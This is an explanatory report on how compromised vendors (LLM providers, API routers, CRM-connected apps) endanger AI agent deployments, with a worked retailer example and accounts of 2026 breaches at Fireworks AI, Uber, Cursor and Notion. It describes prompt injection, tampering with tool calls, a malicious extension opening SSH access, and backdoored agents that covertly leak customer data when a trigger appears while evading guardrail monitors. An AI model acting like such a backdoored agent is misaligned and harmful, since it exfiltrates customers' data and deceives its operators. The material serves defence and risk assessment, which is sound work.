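# Compromised vendors in AI agent deployments: attacks through LLM providers and CRM integrations

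## Which vendors does an AI agent depend on, and what does each one hold?

A compromised vendor is a supplier whose systems, staff accounts or credentials an attacker controls while its customers still trust it. Companies that deploy AI agents can be attacked through several vendors, because they rarely build an agent alone. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The company usually rents the model from an LLM provider, which runs large language models on its own servers and sells access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models they trained, while providers such as Fireworks AI mainly host models trained by others. A second vendor usually holds the company's customer records in a customer relationship management (CRM) platform such as Salesforce, which stores contacts, sales and support cases.

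The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre says that a business that connects a hosted model to its internal data may inherit the provider's weaknesses in patching, monitoring and access control. How much risk it takes on depends on what each vendor can see and do.

### An example deployment

An imaginary online retailer has 200,000 customers. Its AI customer service agent reads cases and contacts from a CRM, sends text to an LLM provider, drafts replies, updates contact details and issues refunds of up to $200. The retailer pays the LLM provider $60,000 a year.

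The agent is a fairly small program on the retailer's own servers. It holds a credential for the CRM, another for the retailer's payment system, and an API key for the LLM provider. An API key is a long random string that the program sends with every request so the provider knows which account to bill. Anyone who has a copy can use it until somebody revokes it.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that such agents run. The program tells the model which tools it may use, carries out the tool calls the model returns, and includes the results in the next request. A tool call is a structured request from the model, such as "issue refund" with an order number and an amount.

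Suppose a customer writes that a $45 kettle arrived cracked, asks for the money back and mentions a new address.

1. The message arrives through a web form and the CRM files it as a case. The CRM now holds it in plain text, and any other product with permission to read cases can see it too.
2. The agent's software fetches the case, presenting its CRM credential. If the CRM handed over an altered case at this point, the software would have no obvious way to notice.
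3. The software sends a first request to the LLM provider, containing the retailer's instructions, the list of tools and the text of the case. The provider decrypts all of it, because the model works on plain text. The model returns a tool call that asks for the customer's contact record and order.
4. The software looks these up in the CRM and sends a second request. In the simplest arrangement the provider keeps no memory between requests, so this one repeats everything in the first and adds the customer's name, address, email and order history.
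5. The model returns two tool calls, one to refund $45 and one to change the address. The software checks that the refund is within the $200 limit, passes it to the payment system and writes the new address to the CRM.
6. A third request reports that both actions succeeded. The model returns a reply to the customer, and the software saves the draft to the case.

The provider never holds a credential for the CRM or the payment system, but whoever controls the provider's output also controls the tool calls in step 5, which the retailer's software carries out with the retailer's own credentials. Xie and colleagues note that if someone tampers with a tool call, the agent executes the tampered version, and the harm depends on what its tools can reach, which here includes contact records and the refund system. The $200 limit still holds because the retailer's software enforces it. If the retailer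 had written the limit only into its instructions to the model, an attacker at the provider could have ignored it.

### Where encryption ends

Every connection in the example uses TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, which protects text only until the receiving machine decrypts it. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists TLS 1.2 or higher for data in transit and AES-256, a strong standard cipher, for stored data. These measures protect against someone who taps the line or steals a disk, but they do little against an attacker who controls the running service, because the service has to read the text to answer it.

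Some companies use an API router, a service or program that passes an agent's requests on to one or more LLM providers. It gives the company a single bill, a single interface and an easy way to switch models when one fails. Routers are common. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* that the hosted router OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, and that LiteLLM, an open-source router, has been downloaded more than 240 million times from the software registry Docker Hub. The download count includes repeat downloads by automated systems, so it is better evidence of heavy use than of the number of companies involved.

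If the retailer used a router, its TLS connection would end there, and the router would open a second one to the provider. The router would therefore hold everything in steps 3 to 6 in plain text. The retailer would present a key issued by the router, and the router would attach a provider key from a pool it manages.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the customer's program and the model, so the agent can't tell a substituted response from the original. A retailer that runs an open-source router on its own servers doesn't have to trust a hosting company, but it still depends on whoever publishes the router's code.

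### OAuth tokens and scopes

The agent's credential for the CRM is an OAuth token rather than an API key. OAuth tokens let one application use another on a customer's behalf without a password. To connect the agent, an administrator at the retailer logs in to the CRM and approves a list of things the agent may do, known as the scope. The CRM then issues an access token and a refresh token. The agent sends the access token with every request, and this token expires, often within hours. The refresh token lasts much longer and is used only to get new access tokens, so nobody has to log in again when one expires.

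CRMs generally accept an access token from anyone who presents it. A second login factor, such as a code sent to a phone, doesn't protect against a stolen token, because the administrator already supplied that factor when approving the connection. A stolen refresh token is worse, since a thief can use it to get new access tokens until someone revokes it. Many platforms also require a secret belonging to the application before they accept a refresh token, but an intruder on the application's servers will probably find both the token and the secret.

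The scope limits what a thief can do. For the work described above, the agent needs to read cases and contacts and to write drafts and contact details. It doesn't need to delete records or create users, so a careful administrator would leave those permissions out. But a scope usually restricts what kind of action the agent can take, and seldom how many records it can reach, so permission to read contacts normally covers all 200,000 even though the agent looks up one customer at a time.

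The agent is probably not the only application with a token, because marketing and sales staff also connect mailing tools, analytics services and website chat products to the CRM. The supplier of each product is a connected vendor, a third company whose product has access to the customer's CRM or other systems, and it keeps its own tokens. A thief who steals those tokens can reach the retailer's records without breaking into the retailer, the CRM company's own systems or the agent, as happened to customers of the chat product Salesloft Drift in 2025.

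Every vendor has its own suppliers, called fourth parties, such as the cloud company that hosts the LLM provider's servers or the service that stores a connected vendor's logs. The retailer has no contract with these suppliers and may not know their names.

### Prompt logging and zero data retention

The data an intruder can steal from a provider depends partly on what the provider has kept. By default, OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it. Some features need to store additional data, which OpenAI calls application state. For the retailer, the logs could contain a month of customer conversations, including the contact records that the software attached in step 4.

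Customers who want less storage can ask for zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store prompts and responses once it has processed a request. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines this as not storing them "at rest after the API response is returned". The arrangement applies to one organization at a time, so a retailer that opens a second organization under the same account needs to have it enabled for that one too.

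The agreement has significant exceptions. Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them. It also caches data for up to 24 hours when a customer uses structured outputs, a feature that forces the model's answer into a fixed format. The agreement doesn't cover data that third-party integrations process, and Anthropic has separate rules for flagged content and legal holds.

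Data retention also depends on the model. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their successors up to version 5.2, unless it expressly authorizes otherwise. It does not offer zero data retention in workspaces where customers can access these models, though eligible customers can keep using earlier models on their existing terms. A retailer may therefore have to choose between the strongest models and the shortest retention, but an earlier model is probably good enough for answering questions about kettles.

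An LLM provider's promise of zero data retention leaves fewer old conversations for an intruder to copy, but it does not stop one from reading requests as they arrive. The promise also does not bind a router or a CRM, which keep their own records.

### The vendors side by side

The table covers the example deployment plus a router and a connected vendor. A fourth party's position depends on which supplier it serves.

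| Party | Data held | Credentials held | Power to alter actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM provider | Every prompt and response during processing; logs and stored files, depending on the terms | Records of the API keys it has issued; any secret that the retailer puts in a prompt | High: can return any tool call, which the agent runs within the limits of its software |
| API router | The same text as the provider, in both directions; its own logs | Keys it has issued to customers; provider API keys | High: can rewrite requests, responses and tool calls |
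| CRM | All 200,000 contacts and their cases | Issues and checks the OAuth tokens for every connected application | Indirect but broad: can change the records on which the agent acts |
| Connected vendor | Copies of the CRM data it has collected | OAuth access and refresh tokens for the CRM | Indirect, and only if its scope includes writing |
| Fourth party | Whatever the supplier stores with it or sends through it | Any keys or tokens that the supplier keeps there | From none to the same as the supplier's, if it runs the supplier's servers |

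How much data a vendor holds does not determine how much control it has over the agent's actions. The CRM holds by far the most data but cannot directly control tool calls. A router may store no data and still be able to change a $45 refund to $200.

### What counts as vendor compromise

Vendor compromise differs from other problems with customer service agents in what the attacker can access. A malicious customer who lies about a cracked kettle can use only the web form. The retailer already expects dishonest claims, and the model receives the lie as something a customer wrote.

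In indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and hopes that the model follows them. *SoK* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) calls this adversary a "man in the environment". Unlike a man in the middle, who attacks the channel, this adversary doesn't compromise the model's weights, the system prompt or the hosting infrastructure. The attack succeeds only if the model follows the hidden instructions, so a more resistant model helps. But it doesn't help against an attacker who controls the provider or the router, because that attacker can bypass the model and write the tool call directly.

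A compromised vendor may keep providing good service for weeks, so the retailer may not notice the attack. In an outage with no attacker, the agent stops answering, the retailer notices, and staff handle the cases by hand.

These events can cause one another. For example, an attacker with a connected vendor's token could write hidden instructions into a CRM case, so that a vendor compromise leads to a prompt injection and the defences have to deal with both.

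### How OWASP classifies the risk

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation known for its lists of common software security risks, publishes one list for applications built on language models and another for agents. Supply chain risk is fourth on both.

OWASP (2026) released its current list of the top 10 security risks for LLM applications in August 2026. Three-quarters of the ranking's weight comes from a vote among practitioners and one quarter from 7,714 recorded incidents. Supply chain ranked third in the previous edition, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). As summarized in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the supply chain entry covers third-party models, training data, adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model's behaviour) and model files, as well as ordinary software dependencies.

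The older text, OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, mostly describes a company that downloads a model and runs it. Most of its thirteen attack scenarios involve a tampered model, adapter, dataset or software package. Attacks on shared cloud infrastructure come closest to a break-in at a hosted provider. The entry also advises companies to vet their suppliers and regularly review their security and terms.

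The agent list, which OWASP (2025) published in December, fits the retailer better. Its entry ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, covers third-party agents, tools and related components that may be "malicious, compromised, or tampered with in transit" (quoted in *Attacking & Threat Modeling The Agentic Top Ten*, Cox, 2026). Tampering in transit fairly describes what a hostile router does. The entry also covers components that an agent loads while running, which a check before deployment would miss.

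Misused credentials come under a separate entry, ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by the list's co-lead, gives the example of a powerful access token that leaks from one agent to a less privileged one. An attacker then uses the token to delete or expose private code. A break-in at the retailer's LLM provider would come under ASI04, and abuse of a token leaked by the agent would come under ASI03. The website chat product doesn't fit neatly under either entry, because the agent never calls it and shares no token with it. A security team that lists only the components its agent uses would miss that product, even though the product's token gives access to the same 200,000 records.

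## What could an attacker do from inside an LLM provider?

What an attacker can do inside an LLM provider depends on the access they gain. Someone with a stolen password for a storage account can copy old files but can't reach live traffic. Someone who can run code on a server that answers requests can read them as they arrive, and may be able to change the answers. The provider's own staff have the widest access. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes an "insider or operator" who can reach logs, prompts, data stores, model versions and deployment settings. An outsider who takes over the right staff account can reach them too.

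### Reading live prompts

An attacker needs access to only one machine that handles prompts in plain text to read the prompts passing through it. In November 2026, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, to take control of a server at the provider NEAR AI. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have watched customers' requests on that server on November 8, including requests in confidential mode. This mode runs the model in a hardware-protected area that the provider itself can't look into, but it didn't protect the requests because the flaw was in software running inside that area.

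Other intruders have stayed much longer. HD Moore of the security company Dragos put canary tokens (unique links and fake credentials) into about two million prompts, so that any use of a token would reveal that somebody had read the prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three provider breaches found this way. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) adds that the thefts went on for months and that none of the three providers knew until the researchers told them. In the largest breach, the thief had requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests the thief copied traffic where it first arrived. Some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention flag.

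In the example deployment, the attacker would see the case and contact record of each customer who wrote in, but not all 200,000 contacts at once. If 200 customers a day wrote in, an attacker who stayed for four months would collect the details of up to 24,000 people.

The retailer would almost certainly not notice the copying, because it doesn't change the responses or cause anything unusual on the retailer's own servers. To find out, the retailer would have to hear from the provider or plant canary credentials.

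### Reading stored prompts and logs

Stored text is easier to steal because the attacker needs only a credential for the system that holds it and doesn't have to be connected when the customer writes. In the retailer's case, the attacker could steal a month of conversations.

Copies of customer data can also sit outside the main logs. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that an intruder used a leaked credential to download samples of customer prompts, which Together AI had kept in a private repository from software testing. At NEAR AI, an intruder took chat history, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older hosting system, and logs exposed the API keys of two other customers.

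Removing account names from stored text gives the retailer little protection. After chat transcripts were stolen from Fireworks AI, Notion told customers that most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them, and that they contained no tool call results (*Fireworks AI incident*, 2026). The retailer's prompts do contain tool call results, including contact records, so anyone who read a stored prompt would know whose it was.

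A thief can download stored data in minutes and leave, and again the retailer would see nothing. The retailer would depend on the provider to discover the theft, work out which customers it affected and tell them.

### Using secrets and provider-held credentials

Prompts often contain passwords and keys because employees paste them in when asking for help or developers put them in the agent's instructions. A thief who finds one can use it to get into another system. In Moore's study, thieves tested some of the planted keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, within hours. The Hacker News reports that they listed stored files, searched for more secrets, and tried to create new user accounts and new keys for Amazon's language models. If the retailer had put its payment system key in the prompt, a thief could bypass the $200 limit by contacting the payment system directly.

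The provider may also hold credentials that customers gave it on purpose. The retailer's provider has none, but some providers run the tools or host the whole agent, which requires a token for the customer's CRM. An attacker who stole such a token could read all 200,000 contacts without waiting for anyone to write in. The retailer could notice this by checking its CRM logs for connections from an unfamiliar address or a large number of reads.

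### LLMjacking

API keys for the LLM provider itself are valuable even to a thief who has no interest in the victim's products or customers. LLMjacking means using or reselling stolen access to language models at the victim's expense. It is probably the most common use of stolen model keys, because one victim's access is worth about as much as another's and buyers are easy to find. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes buyers who had been banned by providers or lived in sanctioned countries.

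TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers* puts the possible cost at up to $46,000 a day, and by September 2024 Sysdig had raised its estimate to over $100,000. Later figures come from actual incidents. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. According to Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, the report found fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals reaching $1 million at some organizations before anyone revoked the access. The victims included retailers.

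Google also found that some groups specialize in breaking in, while others, known as "LLM Mixers", pool the stolen access and resell it through their own routers. Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking, the older practice of mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

For LLMjacking, an attacker needs a working key or a cloud credential that can create one. Many thieves get these from the victim's own code or cloud account, so they don't need to break into the provider. A provider breach is another way to get keys. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks connected its own breaches to the attacks Google described.

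The retailer spends $60,000 a year, or about $164 a day. A day of stolen usage costing $100,000 would equal 20 months of its normal spending, and $1 million would equal almost 17 years. But these are the worst cases Google reported, and a small customer would probably hit the provider's usage limits first. The retailer could notice the theft within hours if it checked its usage daily or set an alert. If it waited for the monthly invoice, most of the loss would already have occurred.

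An attacker would need access to the provider's systems, not just a stolen key, to read the retailer's conversations as they happened or alter the agent's responses.

### Changing a response or tool call

To change a response, an attacker must be able to modify live traffic, not just copy it. Controlling the server that runs the model, or the gateway in front of it, would allow this. Security Arsenal describes a decoy model server that received a real session from a coding agent. The session included the conversation history and a list of every function the agent could run on the developer's machine. The server's operator didn't interfere, but could have sent back tool calls of their choice.

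Suppose the attacker controls the server that answers the retailer. The model returns a tool call to refund $45 for the cracked kettle, and the attacker changes the amount to $200 before the response leaves the provider. The altered response reaches the retailer over a valid encrypted connection from the correct address. The retailer's software checks that the call has the right format, that the agent may issue refunds and that the amount is within the limit. The call passes, so the payment system sends $200.

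The software then reports the refund to the model in its next request. The attacker can alter the model's response to that request too, so that the draft reply mentions only $45. The retailer's log shows a $200 refund that the model apparently requested, so anyone who found it would probably blame the model.

Refunds normally go back to the card that paid, so the attacker would profit only from orders they or an accomplice placed. Raising other customers' refunds would just cost the retailer money. For example, raising fifty refunds from $45 to $200 would cost an extra $7,750.

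Changing the customer's contact details could be worth more to the attacker. The customer also mentioned a new address, so the retailer expects an update to the record. If the attacker added their own email address to that update, they would receive later messages about the account, perhaps including password reset links. The $200 limit doesn't apply to contact details. The customer might notice that messages had stopped arriving, but might not connect this with the conversation about the kettle.

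An attacker could also exploit tool calls that only read data. The results of each lookup go back to the provider, so the attacker could request records unrelated to the case. Unless the software limits lookups to the customer who wrote in, the attacker could gradually copy the CRM without holding a CRM credential.

The retailer could notice some of these changes by comparing each action with information the provider doesn't control. Its software could easily catch a $200 refund on a $45 kettle by looking up the price, but that check would miss a $45 refund for a customer who had only asked about delivery.

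### Changing the model or its configuration

An attacker with access to the provider's deployment systems could change how the model behaves for many customers at once. The simplest changes, which don't alter the model itself, include adding hidden instructions to every request, switching on logging or replacing the current version with an older one. Customers may not notice such changes. The Hacker News reports that one seller on a marketplace for model access was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens, or word fragments, to every prompt. The seller did this on its own service, without a break-in.

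An attacker could also target the files that come with a model, such as the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model works with and back again. ControlPlane's *tampered tokenizers an ai supply chain meltdown* describes how a tampered tokenizer can alter a model's output after the model has finished, while the user sees a normal result.

The most lasting change would be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model reads a particular trigger. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three ways of planting one in an AI agent:

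- An attacker supplies tampered examples for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job.
- An attacker publishes a model that already has a backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data.
- An attacker hides instructions in a web page or tool output. Another agent that is collecting training examples follows them, and its actions end up in the training data.

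The tests used WebArena, a set of web browsing tasks, and τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. In the retail example, the trigger was an ordinary-looking privacy notice in a customer's record. After reading it, the agent sent the customer's details to an outside server and then finished the task as usual. The table gives the share of tasks in which agents leaked data.

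| Method | Customer service tasks | Web browsing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered examples | 97%, with 100 poisoned samples (2.5%) | 99%, with 454 poisoned samples (1%) |
| Backdoored model after clean fine-tuning | Over 90% | 100% |
| Hidden instructions during data collection | 100%, with 5% of the data poisoned | About 92%, with 2.3% poisoned |

The backdoored models in the second row were trained on more heavily poisoned data, with 50% of it poisoned for customer service and 25% for web browsing. In customer service, 40 tampered examples had no effect, but the leak rate jumped from about 1% of tasks with 80 examples to 97% with 100.

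The third method adds fine-tuning to ordinary prompt injection. Before fine-tuning, the same hidden instructions worked in only 17% of customer service tasks and 41% of web tasks.

None of the defences solved the problem. Four guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, each caught less than 8% of the directly tampered samples. The one that caught the most on customer service data also flagged 52% of the harmless samples, because they contained addresses and card details. One guardrail did better against hidden instructions on web pages, catching 69% of the poisoned samples with no false alarms, but it missed over 350.

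Two guardrails that monitored the agent left the leak rate at 100% in customer service. A method that checks for suspicious changes in a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, detected every attack. But it also flagged 97% of harmless customer service tasks and all the harmless web tasks, so its warnings were useless. Further training that rewarded the agent for completing tasks improved its performance on normal tasks by about 10 percentage points but left the backdoor intact.

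These results apply only partly to a breached provider. The experiments used fairly small open models (up to 32 billion parameters), and the researchers controlled the training. They did not test whether an intruder could replace a large commercial model without the provider's staff noticing. The retailer's agent also has no tool for sending data to an arbitrary server, so an attacker would have to train the model to take a different action, such as changing an email address. Boisvert and colleagues tested one other action, sending a web agent to the attacker's site. The attack worked in 69% of tasks, but the agent completed only 5% of its normal tasks, a failure the company would soon notice.

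The closest match would be a retailer that stores its own training data with the provider. If the retailer fine-tuned a model on 4,000 past conversations, an intruder who could edit the training file might need to add only about 100 tampered conversations. Intruders at Fireworks reached customer datasets, according to Greig, though there is no sign that they changed any.

An attacker who can alter tool calls directly has little need for a backdoor in the short term, but a backdoor could keep working after the provider removed the attacker. The retailer would be unlikely to find it by testing the agent, because a backdoored model works normally until the trigger appears.

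### Cutting off service

An attacker who controls the provider's servers could shut them down or delete what they need to run. A thief with only an API key could have a similar effect by using up the retailer's quota, the maximum usage the provider allows. The researchers quoted by TechRadar warn that this can block a company's legitimate use of models. A strict spending limit protects the retailer from a huge bill, but the agent also stops if a thief reaches the limit.

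Precautions can also interrupt service. NEAR AI took a chat product offline after its breach, and Notion switched off a feature that relied on Fireworks.

The retailer would notice an outage within minutes, and customers would wait longer for replies. The outage alone would not expose records or cause false refunds.

### Evidence for each capability

As of early December 2026, no breached LLM provider is publicly known to have served altered responses, although researchers have caught API routers doing so. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Canary credentials, which can expose someone reading prompts, don't detect altered responses. Providers that failed to notice months of copying might also miss a few altered tool calls, and a customer who saw one would probably assume the model had made a mistake.

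Another, more reassuring explanation is that the attackers seen so far mostly wanted credentials and model access to use or sell. They could get both without altering responses, which takes more access and risks alerting customers.

The table sorts the capabilities by the strongest public evidence for each, not by difficulty. Changing one response, for example, is probably easier than planting a backdoor.

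| Capability | Strongest evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reading live prompts | Seen in real breaches | Thefts at three providers in Moore's study |
| Reading stored prompts and logs | Seen in real breaches | Data taken from NEAR AI, Fireworks and Together AI |
| Using secrets and credentials | Seen in real breaches | Thieves tried AWS keys planted in prompts |
| Changing a response or tool call | Shown in experiments | Tests with API routers; no known case at a breached provider |
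| Changing the model or its configuration | Shown in experiments | Backdoors planted by Boisvert and colleagues; no known case at a breached provider |
| Cutting off service | Only argued to be possible as a deliberate attack | Warnings about used-up quotas; the interruptions at NEAR AI and Notion were precautions |

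## What happened when LLM providers were breached in 2026?

Most of the public evidence about breached LLM providers comes from companies that host open models, whose weights anyone can download. Fireworks AI is the best documented case because three of its customers (the code editor company Cursor, the workspace software company Notion, and Uber) have described what they lost. Together AI, a similar host, also leaked customer prompts. Moore's canary study found thefts that the providers had missed.

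### The two intrusions at Fireworks AI

Fireworks hosts open models and helps companies train models on their own data. It has over 10,000 customers, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal.

On October 6, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had used them to read the settings of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. An evaluation job is a program that scores a model's answers and may need to call other services to do so. Customers had therefore stored API keys and tokens in the settings, where the intruder could read them. Fireworks said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or live requests, according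 to the summary in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026).

A month later, in an update on November 9, Fireworks said the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and unfinished models. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the update, lists addresses, invoices, account balances and usage records among the billing data. Fireworks doesn't store card numbers, so the intruder couldn't take those.

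The update also described a separate intrusion through an outside cloud company that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines. That company had a security incident on October 23, and the next day the attacker used it to reach Fireworks' development machines and run a program there, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day, according to 杨, and has seen no successful attack on its customer-facing systems since October 25.

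Fireworks blames a criminal group engaged in LLMjacking. But Bloomberg reports that the evidence links this group to the early October intrusion, and that Fireworks gave no information about who was responsible on October 24. As of mid-November, Fireworks also had not said how the attacker first obtained its internal credentials, so customers can't judge whether the company has fixed the original weakness.

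While investigating, Fireworks temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading their datasets for training and batch jobs. It also moved some training work to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection.

### Uber's driver's license records

An intruder used credentials stolen from a service provider to open a cloud storage account that Uber had created for the provider's work. The intruder viewed images of driver's licenses and extracted names, home addresses, dates of birth and license numbers. The breach affected 149,346 people, all in the United States, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026). Four days earlier, the only public figures were from notices in three states, which listed about 7,870 people.

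Uber's public notice referred to a service provider. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) credits TechCrunch with identifying it as Fireworks. *Uber Driver Data Exposed in Fireworks AI Breach* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Uber confirmed the connection.

Uber said its security systems raised no alert because the intruder used valid credentials. A storage system that checks only whether a credential is genuine can't tell a thief from the provider. Alerts for connections from unfamiliar networks or for unusually large downloads might have detected the theft, but only if the intruder's activity differed enough from that of the provider's software.

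Uber had given the provider a separate storage environment, which limited the damage. The thief got everything in that environment, but according to Uber, the stolen credentials didn't open any of its other systems.

David, citing the notice that Uber sent to Iowa's attorney general, reports that the intruder accessed Uber's data on October 7, a day after Fireworks had found the misuse and begun to contain it. Fireworks told Uber on October 9, and Uber cut the connections. Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the investigation established on October 13 that the intruder had accessed Uber's data.

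A warning on October 6 might therefore have given Uber time to revoke the credentials before anyone used them, if Fireworks already knew which customers' credentials were at risk. It may not have known, because a provider that discovers misuse of an internal account often needs days to work out what the account could reach. On the first day, the provider could still warn every customer whose credentials it holds, though some of those warnings would be false alarms.

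The retailer in the example deployment could end up in Uber's position without changing its agent. If it exported its customers' records to a storage folder so the provider could train a model on its past cases, an intruder with the provider's credentials for that folder could copy all 200,000 contacts at once.

### Cursor's agent traces and the tampered extension

Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It keeps traces of some agent sessions, which are records of what the agent read, wrote and ran, and it had shared some of these with Fireworks. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, dated November 13, describes how the attacker moved from there into the company's own systems:

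1. Cursor had issued Fireworks an access key to a storage bucket, an online folder that Cursor used for sharing data. The key could read files but not change them.
2. The attacker obtained the key, which Cursor says Fireworks had exposed, and copied coding agent traces. Most were from 2025. All came from users who had not switched on Privacy Mode, whose data Cursor was allowed to use for training.
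3. A small number of traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. Starting with those, the attacker got into some of the online services that Cursor uses to run its business.
4. In those services the attacker found archived source code, customer support emails, contact details, summaries of some agent conversations and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
5. On October 29, the attacker used another stolen credential to put malicious copies of an extension on the server that supplied Cursor's extension marketplace.

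The extension was a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that Anthropic hadn't published. Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, gives the hours as about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time. At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions in those 11 hours.

Once installed, the malicious copy collected details about the computer, such as the user's name, public internet address and the email address set in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. It then tried to give the attacker access through SSH, the standard way to log in to another machine remotely. It added the attacker's key to the list of accepted keys, tried to turn on the SSH service, and opened a connection from the user's computer to the attacker's server. Many firewalls block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones, so this often works where a direct login would fail. Background scripts retried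 the connection about once a minute and kept running even if the user removed the extension.

The last step, turning on SSH, failed on most computers because it requires administrator rights, which the extension usually lacked, and because the attacker's code contained errors. Cursor got the cloud company hosting the attacker's server to take it offline, but still told affected users to replace any credentials the attacker could have reached from their machines.

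Fewer than 0.05% of Cursor users outside Privacy Mode had traces in the stolen data, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. These small percentages are a poor guide to the harm, because the attacker needed only a few credentials that still worked. If the retailer's 200,000 customers had appeared in such a dataset, 0.01% would be 20 people, and exposing one login that an employee had pasted into a case could do more harm than exposing all 20.

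The attack began with a read-only key. Giving a vendor read-only access is sensible, and it stopped the attacker from changing the shared traces, but it couldn't limit what the attacker did with other credentials found in the files. A company therefore has to know what is in the data it shares, including data from a year ago that nobody has looked at since.

Unlike Uber, Cursor says its own monitoring caught the unauthorized activity, though it doesn't say when. Cursor deactivated the key it had issued to Fireworks and began replacing other credentials. In Cursor's account, this came before the tampering on October 29, which suggests the attacker still held credentials that Cursor hadn't found or replaced. Cursor last saw the attacker's activity on November 1 and blocked it.

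The attacker didn't need to alter a model's response to run code on customers' machines. Cursor says the attacker didn't reach its production systems, active requests to models, or the separate system that its official app updates come from. It still moved all its model traffic away from Fireworks as a precaution.

### Notion's chat transcripts

Notion ran open models on Fireworks for its own product. It also sent chats to Fireworks to be sorted by topic and purpose for Insights, a feature that helps companies understand how their staff use Notion's AI. The stolen data came from Insights, and the theft affected fewer than 1% of workspaces, the shared areas where Notion's customers keep their documents.

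Notion learned about the breach in stages. On the evening of November 2, Fireworks reported that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic data made for testing. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted all its data at Fireworks on November 4. On November 6, Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might also have accessed customer data. Fireworks confirmed the final dataset on November 8, and Notion contacted the affected customers the next day.

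Notion acted quickly on each message, but disconnecting and deleting could only prevent further theft. Notion needed a copy of the affected data from Fireworks to identify the customers it had to warn, and the missing labels on most transcripts presumably made this harder. It advised affected customers to treat the material as exposed and to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat.

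Fireworks has said that it found no impact on its inference product, the service that answers live requests, and that this product has zero data retention by default. Notion's loss doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the transcripts were in a dataset, and a policy of not keeping live requests doesn't cover files that a customer's jobs use or produce. A customer that asks only whether its provider keeps prompts could easily miss this difference. The retailer would need to know whether the provider holds any copy of its conversations, for any purpose.

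### Dates from breach to notice

The table measures the time until the company published a notice or began telling the people affected. All dates are in 2026.

| Incident | Intruder's access | Company learned of it | Notice | Time from access to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks, internal credentials | Found October 6; start unknown | October 6 | October 9, first bulletin | At least 3 days |
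| Fireworks, cloud supplier | October 24 | October 24 | November 9, public update | 16 days |
| Uber, license records | October 7 | October 9 | November 10, state filings | 34 days |
| Cursor, agent traces | Not published | Not published | From October 30 | Unknown |
| Cursor, tampered extension | October 29 | October 29 | October 29 | Same day |
| Notion, chat transcripts | Not published | November 6 | November 9 | 16 days if taken on October 24; at least 34 if taken by October 6 |

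Fireworks told Uber within two days of the access, but Uber took another 32 days to file its notices. Most of the delay in telling Notion's customers came before Notion heard that their data might be involved, and it told them within three days of hearing. Neither the drivers nor Notion's customers could have shortened these delays.

As David points out, no one has publicly confirmed that one intrusion caused all three customers' incidents. The intruder opened Uber's storage on October 7, so the intrusion of October 24 can't explain that theft. Cursor's key and Notion's transcripts could have come from either intrusion. The API keys and tokens in the evaluation jobs sound like the kind of credential Cursor lost, but Cursor hasn't said that its key was among them. It is also possible that one group stole credentials and sold them to others, as Google has seen in LLMjacking cases.

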